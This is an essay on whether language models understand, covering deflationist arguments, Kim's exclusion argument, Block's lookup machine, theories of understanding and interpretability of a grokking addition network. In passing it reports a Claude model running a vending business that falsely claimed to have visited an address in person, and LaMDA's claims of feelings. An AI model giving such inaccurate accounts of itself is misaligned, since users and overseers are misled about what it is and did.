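Many deflationists call a language model "just a next-token predictor". In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why these deflationists don't go on to "just a number cruncher", and say that nobody is tempted to. People who say a model is just multiplying matrices plainly are. But the three philosophers' reason for resisting that step also counts against stopping at tokens. They think a thing's function depends on what its makers optimise it for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when the manufacturer added colours and moulds. They call WD-40 "just a water displacer", because it was designed to displace water from machine parts and, though many people use it as a lubricant, the company seems never to have reworked the formula for that purpose. They class language models with Play-Doh, because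 developers optimise them first for predicting tokens and then for answering questions and giving advice.

WD-40 was designed to displace water, but it also loosens stiff hinges. Similarly, a model could be "just a next-token predictor" and still be good at understanding. The argument from function is about what a model is for, but the man wanted to know whether it had grasped what he meant.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, distinguish two forms of justaism. The more common one is "it's just a next-token predictor", which assumes that a simple objective must produce a simple system. They reply with a comparison to evolution, which Scott Alexander also makes, that by this standard humans are "just next-child producers". They admit that the comparison is imperfect. For example, our ancestors' environment may have been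 richer than text from the internet, and so may have favoured more complex abilities. But they point out that people wrote most of the training text for reasons of their own, so a model might predict it better by modelling those reasons. They also note that some prominent theories of the brain give it a predictive objective fairly similar to a language model's.

The other form of the argument is "it's just a machine". If this means that cognition is human by definition, it is valid but uninteresting, because we can't learn anything about machines from it. Biologists once similarly reserved emotion and self-awareness for humans, and they learned a lot by extending the words to animals. A milder version is that we should require strong evidence before crediting a machine with thought, because people were so quick to credit ELIZA with it. Hussain and colleagues accept this danger of crediting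 machines too easily, but they also describe the opposite bias of treating human abilities as too special to exist anywhere else.

They propose holding people and models to the same standards and relying on empirical benchmarks. The first proposal is sound, but the second is incomplete because Hans passed his benchmark for years until someone changed the conditions.

### Four ways to debunk

The phrase "redundant or false" conflates two arguments that *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) separates. In a superfluity argument, a deflationist claims that we don't need the mental state to explain the behaviour, and in an exclusion argument, that the system can't have it. Either argument can be based on how a model was trained or on how it works, so the paper distinguishes four kinds.

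| | Superfluity | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| From training | A model reports experiences because developers trained it on text in which people describe theirs, so its reports are no evidence that it has any. | A model learned to write coherently by predicting text, and only learning among speakers whose intentions one has to work out produces understanding. |
| From mechanism | Successful next-token prediction fully explains a model's apparent assertions, so there is no need to suppose that it has beliefs. | Successive matrix multiplications produce a model's outputs without a body, and only something with a body can feel pain. |

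The argument set out in premises belongs in the bottom row. It is a superfluity argument if its second premise uses the word "redundant" and an exclusion argument if that premise uses "false".

A superfluity argument succeeds only if the debunking explanation competes with the mental one, so that an observer can't accept both. The debunking explanation must also be the better of the two. If the mental explanation is better, the observer should keep it.

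### Kim's argument and the sister's arm

Neuroscience and psychology don't obviously compete as explanations of what people do, so Grzankowski and colleagues think arithmetic and psychology don't obviously compete as explanations of what a model does. A deflationist who wants a general reason to think they do compete can borrow the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, which is about human beings. Suppose the sister reaches for a glass of water because she is thirsty.

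1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Signals in her nerves and muscles were enough to move her arm.
2. Her thirst is not identical to any physical state.
3. An event doesn't have two separate sufficient causes, except in coincidences such as two bullets reaching a victim's heart at once.
4. Reaching for a glass is not a coincidence of that kind.
5. So her thirst didn't cause her arm to move.

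The same argument applies to a language model if "arithmetic" replaces "signals in her nerves and muscles". The first premise is then even easier to check, since anyone with the weights can recompute each number. But the argument doesn't depend on what the system is made of. If it shows that a model's understanding could never affect its replies, it also shows that the sister's thirst could never affect what she does, and that her thoughts had no effect on her words when she said that the model was only multiplying matrices. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore argue that the deflationist must either accept the conclusion for humans too or explain why the accounts compete only in machines. A few philosophers do accept it for humans, but most agree with Jerry Fodor, who wrote that it would be "the end of the world" if his wanting something didn't cause his reaching for it.

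Kim mainly wanted to cast doubt on the second premise, and he didn't conclude that people never act on their thoughts. If a mental state is identical to a physical one, the two aren't rival causes. He thought this solution worked for states such as belief, which we can define by the job they do, but not for the way experiences feel. If he was right, it also works for a model's beliefs, provided that some state inside the model does the job of a belief.

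Stephen Yablo answered the argument differently, with the example of a pigeon trained to peck at red things. The pigeon pecks at a scarlet card, but it would have pecked at a crimson one too, so the card's redness is a better candidate for the cause than its exact shade. Similarly, slightly different activations would have led the model to ask the same question about the father. Perhaps all the activations that would have done so have something in common, such as a record that the father owned the chisel. That record would then be a better candidate for the cause than the exact numbers. Yablo's argument doesn't establish whether a model contains such a record, which researchers would have to investigate.

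The sister might say that people are different because each of us knows firsthand that we have thoughts, whereas our only evidence that a model has any is its replies. This is a fair point about evidence, but it doesn't help her use the second premise. She can't observe her brother's thoughts directly either, and a complete description of his nerve cells wouldn't make her doubt that he had understood her.

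### When a simpler explanation is a worse one

If the two explanations do compete, simplicity can decide between them only if they are equally good in other respects. The deflationist will say that arithmetic is simpler, because we know it is there and need not add a mind. But Grzankowski and colleagues argue that "matrix multiplication" is much less informative than its rival.

The Sally-Anne task is a standard test of whether children grasp that others can have false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. If a model answers "in the basket" because it can keep track of what people believe, it should also succeed with other characters, other objects and quite different stories. Saying that the model answered by multiplying matrices doesn't help us predict how it will do on the next story, because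 this would have been equally true if it had answered "in the box".

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber give a similar example. One model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. The baseball model can list the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. Both models predict the next token, so next-token prediction can't explain the difference.

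A deflationist could correctly object that the full matrix account, with all the weights, predicts every answer, since a computer only has to run it. So Grzankowski and colleagues go too far when they say that such explanations predict nothing. But someone who says "it's just matrix multiplication" without running the model hasn't predicted any answers, and running it gives only one answer at a time, which doesn't tell us what the successes have in common or where the failures begin.

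Similarly, the fact that a model was trained to predict the next token doesn't rule out that it can reason, because next-token prediction includes many smaller tasks. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is arithmetic, and predicting the end of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is logic. A model may fail to learn logic in training, but being trained on prediction isn't evidence that it failed.

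### Arguments that understanding is impossible

An argument that models don't understand has to name a condition that understanding requires and prove that models don't meet it, but it doesn't have to offer a better explanation. In 2021, Bender and three co-authors wrote that text from a language model isn't grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. They reasoned that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". David Leslie draws a similar conclusion in the passage Shevlin quotes about stitching symbol strings together, where he argues that models lack the embodied and social functioning that scientific meaning-making requires.

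These arguments are better than the slogan because they include a specific claim about what is missing, but Grzankowski and colleagues question whether it is missing. A program that learns to predict what people write might come to represent what they intend, and training on human rankings rewards replies that suit the reader. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither shows that a model has learned to represent anyone's intentions. Grzankowski and colleagues put the burden of proof on the deflationist, which is reasonable when the deflationist claims that understanding is impossible, but this is not evidence for the inflationist's view that the model understands.

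Several recent exclusion arguments concern consciousness. According to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026), Alexander Lerchner holds that the nature of computation rules out conscious AI, however good the engineering becomes. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, considers consciousness more likely a property of life than of computation. Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, argues that software can't be conscious because anyone can copy it, reset it and run it again, while an organism lives through each moment once. If any of them is right, no arrangement of matrices is conscious. But each argument depends on a theory of consciousness, and the fact that models multiply matrices only helps to show that the theory applies to them. To conclude that a model doesn't understand, a deflationist would also have to show that understanding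 requires consciousness.

### When a model says that it feels

Deflationists have a much stronger case when a model talks about its own experiences. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published conversations in which the company's model LaMDA said that it was aware of its existence and felt "happy or sad at times". He took this as evidence that it was conscious. When a friend says that she is sad, that is good evidence that she is, because she probably wouldn't have said it otherwise. But LaMDA had learned from an enormous amount of text in which people say that they are happy or sad, so it would be likely to produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything.

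The explanation from training competes with the inflationist's, as Grzankowski and colleagues concede. Shevlin distinguishes it from the argument about matrices. The matrix description is about what a system does at a given moment, which can have true descriptions at many levels, while the explanation from training is about where the model's reports came from. Once we know that they came from other people's reports, it would be a strange coincidence if they were also true of the model.

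A human child also learns the word "hurt" from others, so the deflationist has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't discredit people. The usual answer is that the child learns it by falling over and hearing an adult say "that must hurt", which ties the word to the child's own state. Nothing in a body of text ties the word to a state of the model that learns from it. Models also make claims about themselves that are certainly false. When Anthropic had a copy of Claude run a vending machine business in its offices, the model claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". It made these claims because people write such things about themselves.

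Training can explain why a model says it has experiences, so these reports are not evidence that it does. That doesn't show that the model has no experiences, and its denials are unreliable too, since developers can train a model to say that it has no feelings. The reports would count as evidence only if someone found that they vary with the internal states they are supposed to describe.

Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word* summarises an essay in which the science fiction writer makes a similar argument. Chiang points out that when a model continues a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, nobody thinks it has created two conscious people. He says the "helpful AI chatbot" is just as fictional a character. This is a good reason not to take the chatbot's "I" at face value. But an invented Caesar needs an author who knows how conquerors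 talk, so we can't tell from this argument whether the system that writes the chatbot's lines understands anything.

The argument from training casts doubt on a model's reports of sadness, but it doesn't extend to everything a model does. Training rewards false and true reports of sadness equally because they read exactly the same, whereas a wrong answer to a sum looks different from a right one. If training gives a model the ability to add numbers it has never seen, the model has that ability, wherever it came from. The model may have learned to ask apt questions, like the one about the chisel, from text in which people ask them. But the man's message was probably new to the model, and a question that fits a new message is more like the answer to a sum than like a report of sadness. We can't tell from the model's training history whether it found the question by a shallow method or a deep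 one. If it had told him "I understand how you feel", he should have given that very little weight.

### What a design can't compute

A model's mechanism can also limit what it can do. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces a token. Suppose a user lists the swaps in a shell game with five cups and asks for the ball's final position in one word. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer with fixed depth and limited numerical precision can't answer correctly for lists of every length. The task becomes easy if the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, because every token it writes gives it another pass through all the layers. Millière and Buckner likewise say that the proven bounds on transformers no longer hold after certain changes to the architecture or to how people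 run the model.

Multiplying matrices is a good way to follow the ball. Each swap is a five-by-five matrix of ones and zeros, and the product of all the matrices gives the final arrangement. The transformer's limit comes instead from its number of layers, which stays the same however long the list is. The sister could use a limit of this kind against her brother's view if she could show that understanding his message takes more steps than the model has, which would be the evidence of inherent incapacity that Millière and Buckner ask for.

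Training can create limits too. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) gave models a map of several paths that start at the same point, and asked for the route to a goal at the end of one of them. Only the first step is hard, because it requires looking ahead to see which path leads to the goal. During training, the models always saw the correct route so far, so they could get every later step right by following the path they were already on. They learned this shortcut, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call a Clever Hans cheat, instead of learning to look ahead, so they could only guess the first step. Preliminary evidence in the paper indicates that training a model to predict several tokens at once solves the problem, which suggests that the training method caused the failure rather than the network.

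Such a failure also doesn't show that a model can't do difficult tasks by predicting one token at a time. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) cites a proof that next-token predictors can approximate any function that a computer can compute efficiently. Like the result about random networks with trained inputs and outputs, this proof concerns what a model could do with suitable weights, whereas the path-finding experiment tested what training actually produced. The man can learn about the model he was talking to only from the second kind of evidence.

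### Pattern matching and matrix multiplication

"It's just matching patterns" can be a claim about a model's algorithm, though people often use it as if it meant the same as "it's just multiplying matrices". In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Keyon Vafa makes such a claim about a model that gave directions around Manhattan, saying that it had memorised countless rules and had no stable map of the city. If he is right, the model's directions for different journeys won't all fit on one map, which researchers can check. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) asks more generally whether models rely on superficial statistics or form internal structures that can support a comparison with human understanding.

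Some psychologists expect a model to fail when they change the details of the Sally-Anne story. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that this prediction comes from the hypothesis that the model matches superficial features of the story, not from the fact that it predicts tokens or multiplies matrices. A model that kept track of Sally's beliefs would also predict tokens and multiply matrices.

Some invented numbers make the difference plain. Suppose a model that tracks beliefs would pass each new version of the story with a probability of 0.9, and a model that matches surface features would pass each with a probability of 0.4. An observer who thinks the two equally likely tries four new versions, each an independent test. If the model passes all four, the odds that it tracks beliefs are

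0.9⁴ ÷ 0.4⁴ = 0.6561 ÷ 0.0256 ≈ 26 to 1

If the model passes only one, the odds are 96 to 1 against. If somebody tells the observer before the test that the model multiplies matrices, the odds stay at 1 to 1, because both kinds of model do so with probability 1.

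## What understanding requires, and when the mechanism matters

A model that passes every new version of the Sally-Anne story is probably keeping track of what Sally believes. Whether it also understands the story depends on what understanding is, and the word has several meanings even in ordinary use. Baumberger's *Types of understanding* distinguishes understanding that something is so, understanding why or how it is so, and understanding a whole subject. The sister might understand that her brother kept a chisel, why he kept it, or woodwork in general.

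Understanding usually takes more than knowing a fact. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out, a person can know that it is raining just by looking and still know very little about what rain is or why it falls. Philosophers disagree about what else understanding requires, so they also disagree about what would count as evidence of it.

### Four accounts of understanding

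On the simplest account, understanding a subject is the ability to answer questions about it, explain the answers and handle new cases. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding entirely by answers. They treat a subject as a set of possible questions and score each answer from 0 to 1. A person or machine understands the subject if its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer, which scores 0.

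If "almost never" means less than once in a thousand questions, an examiner needs about 3,000 random questions without a ridiculous answer to be reasonably confident that a system meets the standard. A system that gave ridiculous answers at a rate of exactly one in a thousand would still pass that test about 5 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Asking for explanations shortens the test, because a pupil who can explain how to carry a digit has in effect answered many sums that the examiner did not ask.

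Many philosophers think these abilities come from something more basic, a grasp of how things connect. For Jonathan Kvanvig, these are explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information. Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, argues that we primarily understand causal relationships in the world rather than sets of propositions. Suppose someone understands why a metal bar rusted. On Kvanvig's account, she sees how this fact fits with her other beliefs about metal and damp air, while on Grimm's, she grasps what damp air does to metal. The difference matters for a system that has been trained on many sentences about rust but has had no contact with metal bars.

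On Alison Hills's account, someone who understands why the bar rusted can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and work out what would happen in a similar but different case, such as a painted bar.

A third account requires an internal model of the subject. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, say that human understanding is based on concepts, which they describe as mental models of things, situations and events, including what causes what. These models let people predict what will happen in new circumstances, reason about what would have happened in others, and test their ideas by intervening. Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, also ties understanding to action, saying that an agent who understands why something happens must be able to use its representation of the explanation to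 form rational intentions in many different conditions. On this account, good answers are only indirect evidence of understanding, so a researcher would also want to find the model inside the system and show that the system uses it.

Some people think that understanding must also be conscious. For example, Nes, in *Sense of Natural Meaning in Conscious Inference*, holds that fluent understanding of speech involves a sense of what the words mean. Feeling that you understand isn't enough, since a student can feel sure of a proof she doesn't understand, and Henk de Regt argues that the feeling isn't necessary either. But defenders of the view can reply that understanding requires awareness of how ideas connect, not the satisfaction that comes with it. Evidence that a machine understands would then have to include evidence that it is conscious, and neither good answers nor a good internal model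 would provide that on its own.

### A pupil, a calculator and a joiner

These accounts lead to different conclusions about some familiar cases. One is a pupil who has memorised the answer to every question in his textbook without following any of them. Another is a pocket calculator that gets sums right. A third is a joiner who sees at once how to cut any piece of wood he picks up but, when his son asks how he knows, can only say that you feel it.

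| Account | Pupil | Calculator | Joiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Only for questions in the book | For bare sums, but not for explanations | At the bench, but not in an interview |
| Grasp of connections | No | No, though its designers had one | Yes, if people can grasp connections without words |
| Internal model | No | At most a model of the digits | Probably |
| Conscious grasp | No, though he may feel that he has one | Presumably not | Yes |

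Calculators are a problem for anyone who judges understanding by answers alone. One of Leyton-Brown and Shoham's example question sets consists of arithmetic problems, each made by drawing two numbers between zero and a million and one of the four basic operations. A good calculator meets their standard for that set. They also say that a subject should include natural rephrasings of its questions, which a calculator can't read. But a simple program could turn "What do seven and five make?" into 7 + 5, and adding that program would hardly give the calculator an understanding of numbers.

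The joiner would do badly on any test made up of questions. Yet he adjusts his cut to a knot or a twist in the grain that he has never met in quite that form, which is good evidence that he grasps how wood behaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for the possibility that people grasp causes directly by handling things and only afterwards represent them in the mind. Language models have the opposite profile. They have read so many explanations that they easily produce new ones, so an explanation from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than one from the joiner would be.

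The pupil's case looks easy because he can't answer a question that isn't in the book. But suppose the book contained every question anyone could ask.

### Block's lookup machine

In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagined a machine with such a book. Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then needs only a simple procedure to reply.

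1. The user types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The user types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on.

If the man told this machine about the chisel, it might well reply "Did your father ever try to teach you?", because a programmer had thought of that reply years before. Changing the details would expose ELIZA, but not this machine. If he wrote that he had never met his father, his message would begin a different set of stored conversations, and the reply would fit again. For an hour, the machine's behaviour would support the belief that it understood him. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it displays is that of its programmers.

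He compares the machine to a man named Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones uses each grandmaster's moves against the other, so he plays brilliantly in both games. Once we learn his method, we stop treating his play as evidence that he is a genius, though the moves are as good as before.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. By intelligence he means having thought or reason, but his conclusion also applies to understanding if a machine that doesn't think can't understand. In that case, facts about the mechanism can override the evidence from behaviour that a machine understands. The sister's remark about matrices doesn't override that evidence. Engineers could write Blockhead's list as a matrix, but the reason to deny that Blockhead understood would still be that it looked up its answers.

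Block thinks a system could be intelligent without processing information as people do. He imagines Martians who talk, trade and make films much as we do, but whose minds process information quite differently, and he says it would be chauvinism to deny them intelligence on that ground. He claims only that at least one kind of processing rules out intelligence. So the differences between a transformer and a brain don't show, by themselves, that a transformer can't understand.

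### Objections to Block's argument

Block holds that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a person's intelligence is his own even if his parents worked hard to produce it. This is his reply to the objection that, by his reasoning, any machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. Blockhead is different because a programmer thought of each reply. Block adds in a footnote that even this isn't essential, since the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident, because its processing would be just as elementary. A sceptic about language models therefore has to show that a model does little more than look up the words people wrote, not just that it learned mostly from them.

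Leyton-Brown and Shoham reject arguments like Block's. They say that probing a system's internal state provides no useful information beyond how well it answers questions, so by their definition Blockhead understands whatever it can answer questions about. They could dismiss the intuition that it doesn't as a reaction to a machine that nobody could build. But their position is harder to defend for real systems, since nobody can ask a real system every question. Knowing how it produces its answers helps predict the ones it hasn't given yet.

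Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, suggests another way to resist Block. On this view, how somebody came to a belief matters for judging whether he knows something, but we judge whether he understands it by the achievement. Block could accept this and still deny that Blockhead understands, because he regards its replies as the programmers' achievement.

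The answer would be less clear if people turned out to work like Blockhead. If neuroscientists found that the sister had been looking up her replies on a list all her life, few of her friends would conclude that she had never understood them. Block admits he isn't sure what he would say, and compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The case doesn't refute him, because there is overwhelming evidence that people don't work this way, but it suggests that we are confident about Blockhead partly because it is a machine.

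The most obvious objection is that the list would be far too long. Block estimates that an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences and that there might be 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that he is arguing against a definition of intelligence, and that a counterexample only has to be possible to refute a definition.

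Dennett suggested repairing the definition by requiring an intelligent system to give sensible replies without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block points out that this concedes his main claim, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If an intelligent system must avoid exponential growth altogether, people may not qualify. Some version of Block's machine might qualify if the system only has to put off the growth for long enough.

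### Why a language model can't be a complete table

Although the length of the list doesn't defeat Block's argument about the concept of intelligence, it matters a great deal to someone who wonders whether the chatbot on his screen is a Blockhead. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of different inputs of exactly 20 tokens, or about 15 English words, is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

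or about 10⁹⁴. A very large model has roughly a trillion weights, which is 10¹². If each weight takes up 16 bits, it has just enough room for the number of one token. Used as a plain table, the model could therefore store a next token for about one in every 10⁸² of these inputs.

A table could leave out most of the 10⁹⁴ inputs because they are gibberish. But Block's guess of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences, which he calls "utterly arbitrary", is still a thousand sentences for every weight, and they can form 10³⁰ two-sentence sequences.

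So a model that replies sensibly to most new messages can't be looking them all up, and must be using regularities that hold across many messages. But these regularities can be as shallow as ELIZA's templates, which also cover an unlimited number of sentences. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out a partial table with crude rules to fill the gaps.

Block suggested such a hybrid as a more practical version of his machine, with a fairly small number of stored conversations plus tricks like those in Weizenbaum's program. This is a much more serious hypothesis about language models than the full Blockhead, and there is evidence for both parts.

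Models do memorise training data. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which neural networks learned the labels for huge numbers of examples, even though researchers had assigned those labels at random, leaving no rule to find. They also mention lawsuits, including one by the New York Times, that document models reproducing long stretches of copyrighted text. They compare a model that has seen a test's questions in training to a student who found the answer key online, so we can learn little from its good marks. They therefore suggest treating the Blockhead explanation as a null hypothesis that researchers should try to refute. They think the evidence does refute it, because models can also blend patterns from their training text into new outputs.

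Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of BERT, an early language model from Google, which used a trick to come close to human performance on a test of arguments. One item argued that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 shouldn't lose full citizenship for life. The model had to choose whether "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony" fitted the argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did little better than chance.

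### Deep and shallow mental concepts

Block's machine shows at most that understanding is incompatible with one kind of mechanism. Other facts about the mechanism may matter more for some mental concepts than for others. Shevlin distinguishes deep concepts, which require a particular kind of mechanism, from shallow ones, which apply to a system regardless, or almost regardless, of its mechanism.

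His example of a deep concept is mental imagery. Around 4 per cent of people have aphantasia, meaning they report little or no mental imagery. Many of them can still do tasks that other people do by picturing something, such as judging whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. They tend to be slower but more accurate, and brain scans suggest that they rely less on visual areas. We say that they do the task without imagery, not that they have a different kind of imagery, because the concept covers how a person does the task as well as whether she can do it.

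Shevlin also counts nausea as deep, because it depends on particular bodily processes. He thinks that belief and desire may be shallow, so that a machine could have them without working like a brain. He makes the same distinction with verbs of movement. English speakers say that a helicopter flies, even though it works quite differently from a bird, but they don't say that a submarine swims. Shevlin largely accepts that this is a fact about English and doesn't matter to the study of fluids. But he points out that a user who asks whether an AI companion understands her is asking in ordinary words, and a technical report on the companion's architecture may not satisfy her.

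"Understands" seems to fall between the two. If Block is right, it isn't entirely shallow, because a system that looks up every reply doesn't understand. His Martian example suggests that it isn't very deep either, because beings with quite different minds could understand what we say. Someone who thinks it is deep can say that a language model converses without understanding, just as some people with aphantasia mentally rotate objects without imagery. That position is coherent, but its defender has to say which mechanism understanding requires, as psychologists can for imagery, and show that models lack it.

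The depth may also depend on what is being understood. Mitchell and Krakauer describe the argument that understanding a tickle means connecting the word to the sensation, which a model has never felt even though it can use the word. If so, understanding what it is like to lose a father may require grief, or at least a capacity for it, and grief is probably as deep as nausea. Understanding that the chisel belonged to the father and that the son can't use it seems to require much less. So the man could be right that the model understood what he told it, but wrong if he thought it knew how he felt.

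### Three tiers of understanding in a network

If the mechanism matters, a theory of understanding should specify which mechanisms would be evidence of understanding. The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz propose a theory of this kind in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Like Kvanvig and Grimm, they assume that understanding means grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a model connects.

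Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. Its mechanism is a feature, which is a direction in the model's activations. One such feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. State-of-the-world understanding connects things that are related in fact, such as the bridge and San Francisco. The weights of a feed-forward layer can make this connection by turning activity along the bridge's direction into activity along the city's. A model can also track facts that change, as the small model Othello-GPT does with the positions of discs in a board game. Principled understanding connects many facts under one rule, and its mechanism is a circuit that computes the answers.

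Their main example of principled understanding is a small transformer that learned to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. At first it memorised the sums in its training set and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, it began to get nearly all the others right, because it had developed a circuit for this kind of addition.

That comparison is a problem for the proposal, because a calculator also has a compact procedure that gives the right answer to countless new sums. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network discovered its procedure, whereas engineers built the calculator's. But if the trained weights were copied into a second network that had learned nothing, the copy would work out every answer in the same way. If the copy understands addition, discovery isn't necessary for understanding, and it is unclear why the calculator doesn't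 understand addition too. If the copy doesn't, then understanding depends on a system's history as well as its mechanism.

The proposal also assumes that a model grasps a connection when it links two features, and that those features are about bridges and cities. The second assumption depends on what gives an internal state its content. Someone who thinks understanding must be conscious will reject the proposal. Still, it gives researchers something definite to look for. In the man's case, they could check whether one feature responds to his father under different descriptions, and whether the model links the father to the chisel while it reads the message.

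Finding such mechanisms in a model wouldn't show that they produced a particular reply. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of memorised passages, shallow shortcuts and general circuits, which run in parallel and jointly produce the output. They cite an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model's weights that mattered for only a few inputs. This suppressed the model's ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but largely spared its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a passage it had been given. A model might therefore work out one reply and recite the next. To learn whether it understood him, the man would have to find out which mechanisms produced the question about his father.

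## Findings inside models that support attributing understanding

To find out how a model arrived at a reply, the man would need a description more detailed than "multiplying matrices" but far shorter than a list of every weight. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms and representations a trained network uses, have produced some such descriptions. They started with tiny single-task networks and have since moved on to commercial chat models.

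### Addition on a clock

The most completely described network is a small transformer that adds as if on a clock with 113 hours. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 50 makes 37 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023).

On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so seven o'clock is 210 degrees from the top and eight o'clock is 240. These add up to 450 degrees, or one full turn plus 90 degrees, so the hand points to 3, which is the correct time seven hours after eight o'clock.

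A network has no hand to turn, but it can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. The pair for 7 is (−0.87, −0.5) and the pair for 8 is (−0.5, −0.87). Two identities from school trigonometry give the pair for their sum:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

The pair (0, 1) belongs to 90 degrees. To choose an answer, the network compares this pair with the pair for each possible answer by taking their dot product. If c is the angle of the possible answer, then

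score = cos(a + b) × cos c + sin(a + b) × sin c = cos(a + b − c)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct angle. On the 12-hour clock, 3 scores 1, 2 and 4 each score 0.87, and 9 scores −1.

That lead is narrow, and it would be much narrower on a clock with 113 hours. Adding another hand that turns five times as fast widens it. On the added hand, 2 and 4 are 150 degrees away from 3, so each scores −0.87 there and totals zero across the two hands. The right answer, 3, scores 1 on both hands for a total of 2, and no other number totals more than 1.

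Nanda and colleagues found that their network used five clock hands, which turned 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast as the basic one. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

Nobody had programmed this algorithm into the network. The researchers worked it out after noticing that the numbers inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. They then tested their explanation with interventions, which are deliberate changes to a network's activations to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Performance fell to chance when they deleted the five frequencies from the network's output, but improved slightly when they deleted all the others instead.

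They did a similar test one step earlier, on the feed-forward activations. Each of the five hands has a sine and a cosine, which makes ten directions. Keeping only those ten directions halved the network's loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by guessing evenly among 113 answers.

### Why the network gets new sums right

The network's weights now have two true descriptions.

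| Part of the network | Matrix description | Algorithmic description |
|---|---|---|
| Input table | Replaces each number with a vector of 128 entries | Places each number on five clocks |
| Attention and feed-forward steps | Multiply, apply softmax and ReLU, and add | Add the two angles on each clock |
| Output matrix | Takes a dot product for each of 113 answers | Compares the sum with the angle of each answer |

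Only the algorithmic description explains why the network generalises. The network was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, but it gets nearly all the others right. The trigonometric identities hold for any two angles, so a network that adds angles should be able to add pairs it has never seen.

The network at first relied on memorised sums and could later do new ones. Its algorithm changed in between, but the matrix description in the table fits both stages equally well, so it doesn't distinguish the two algorithms.

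Researchers call this late jump in performance grokking, after a word for deep understanding in a Robert Heinlein novel. Nanda and colleagues showed that the network changed gradually inside, even though its performance jumped suddenly. They saved copies of the network during training and deleted the five frequencies from each. Between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass through the training set, deleting them did more and more damage to the network's answers on sums it had already learned. The network was coming to rely on the clocks, although it was still as bad as ever at new sums. Over the next few thousand passes, it lost its memorised answers and its performance on new sums rose sharply.

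The cause seems to be weight decay, a part of many training procedures that keeps pulling every weight towards zero. The clock algorithm needs smaller weights than a memorised list, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never switched from memorising to the algorithm. Millière and Buckner use the case to show philosophers that interpretability can reveal how a network learns an algorithm, as well as which one it learns.

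If this is principled understanding, the tier at which one rule connects many facts, it is very limited. The network can't count objects, compare two numbers or tell that 7 is odd, and it would have learned just as well if the tokens had been the names of 113 flowers arranged in a ring. Nanda and colleagues also say that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks. Their analysis doesn't show that chat models add this way, and chat models may rely on a collection of rules of thumb instead.

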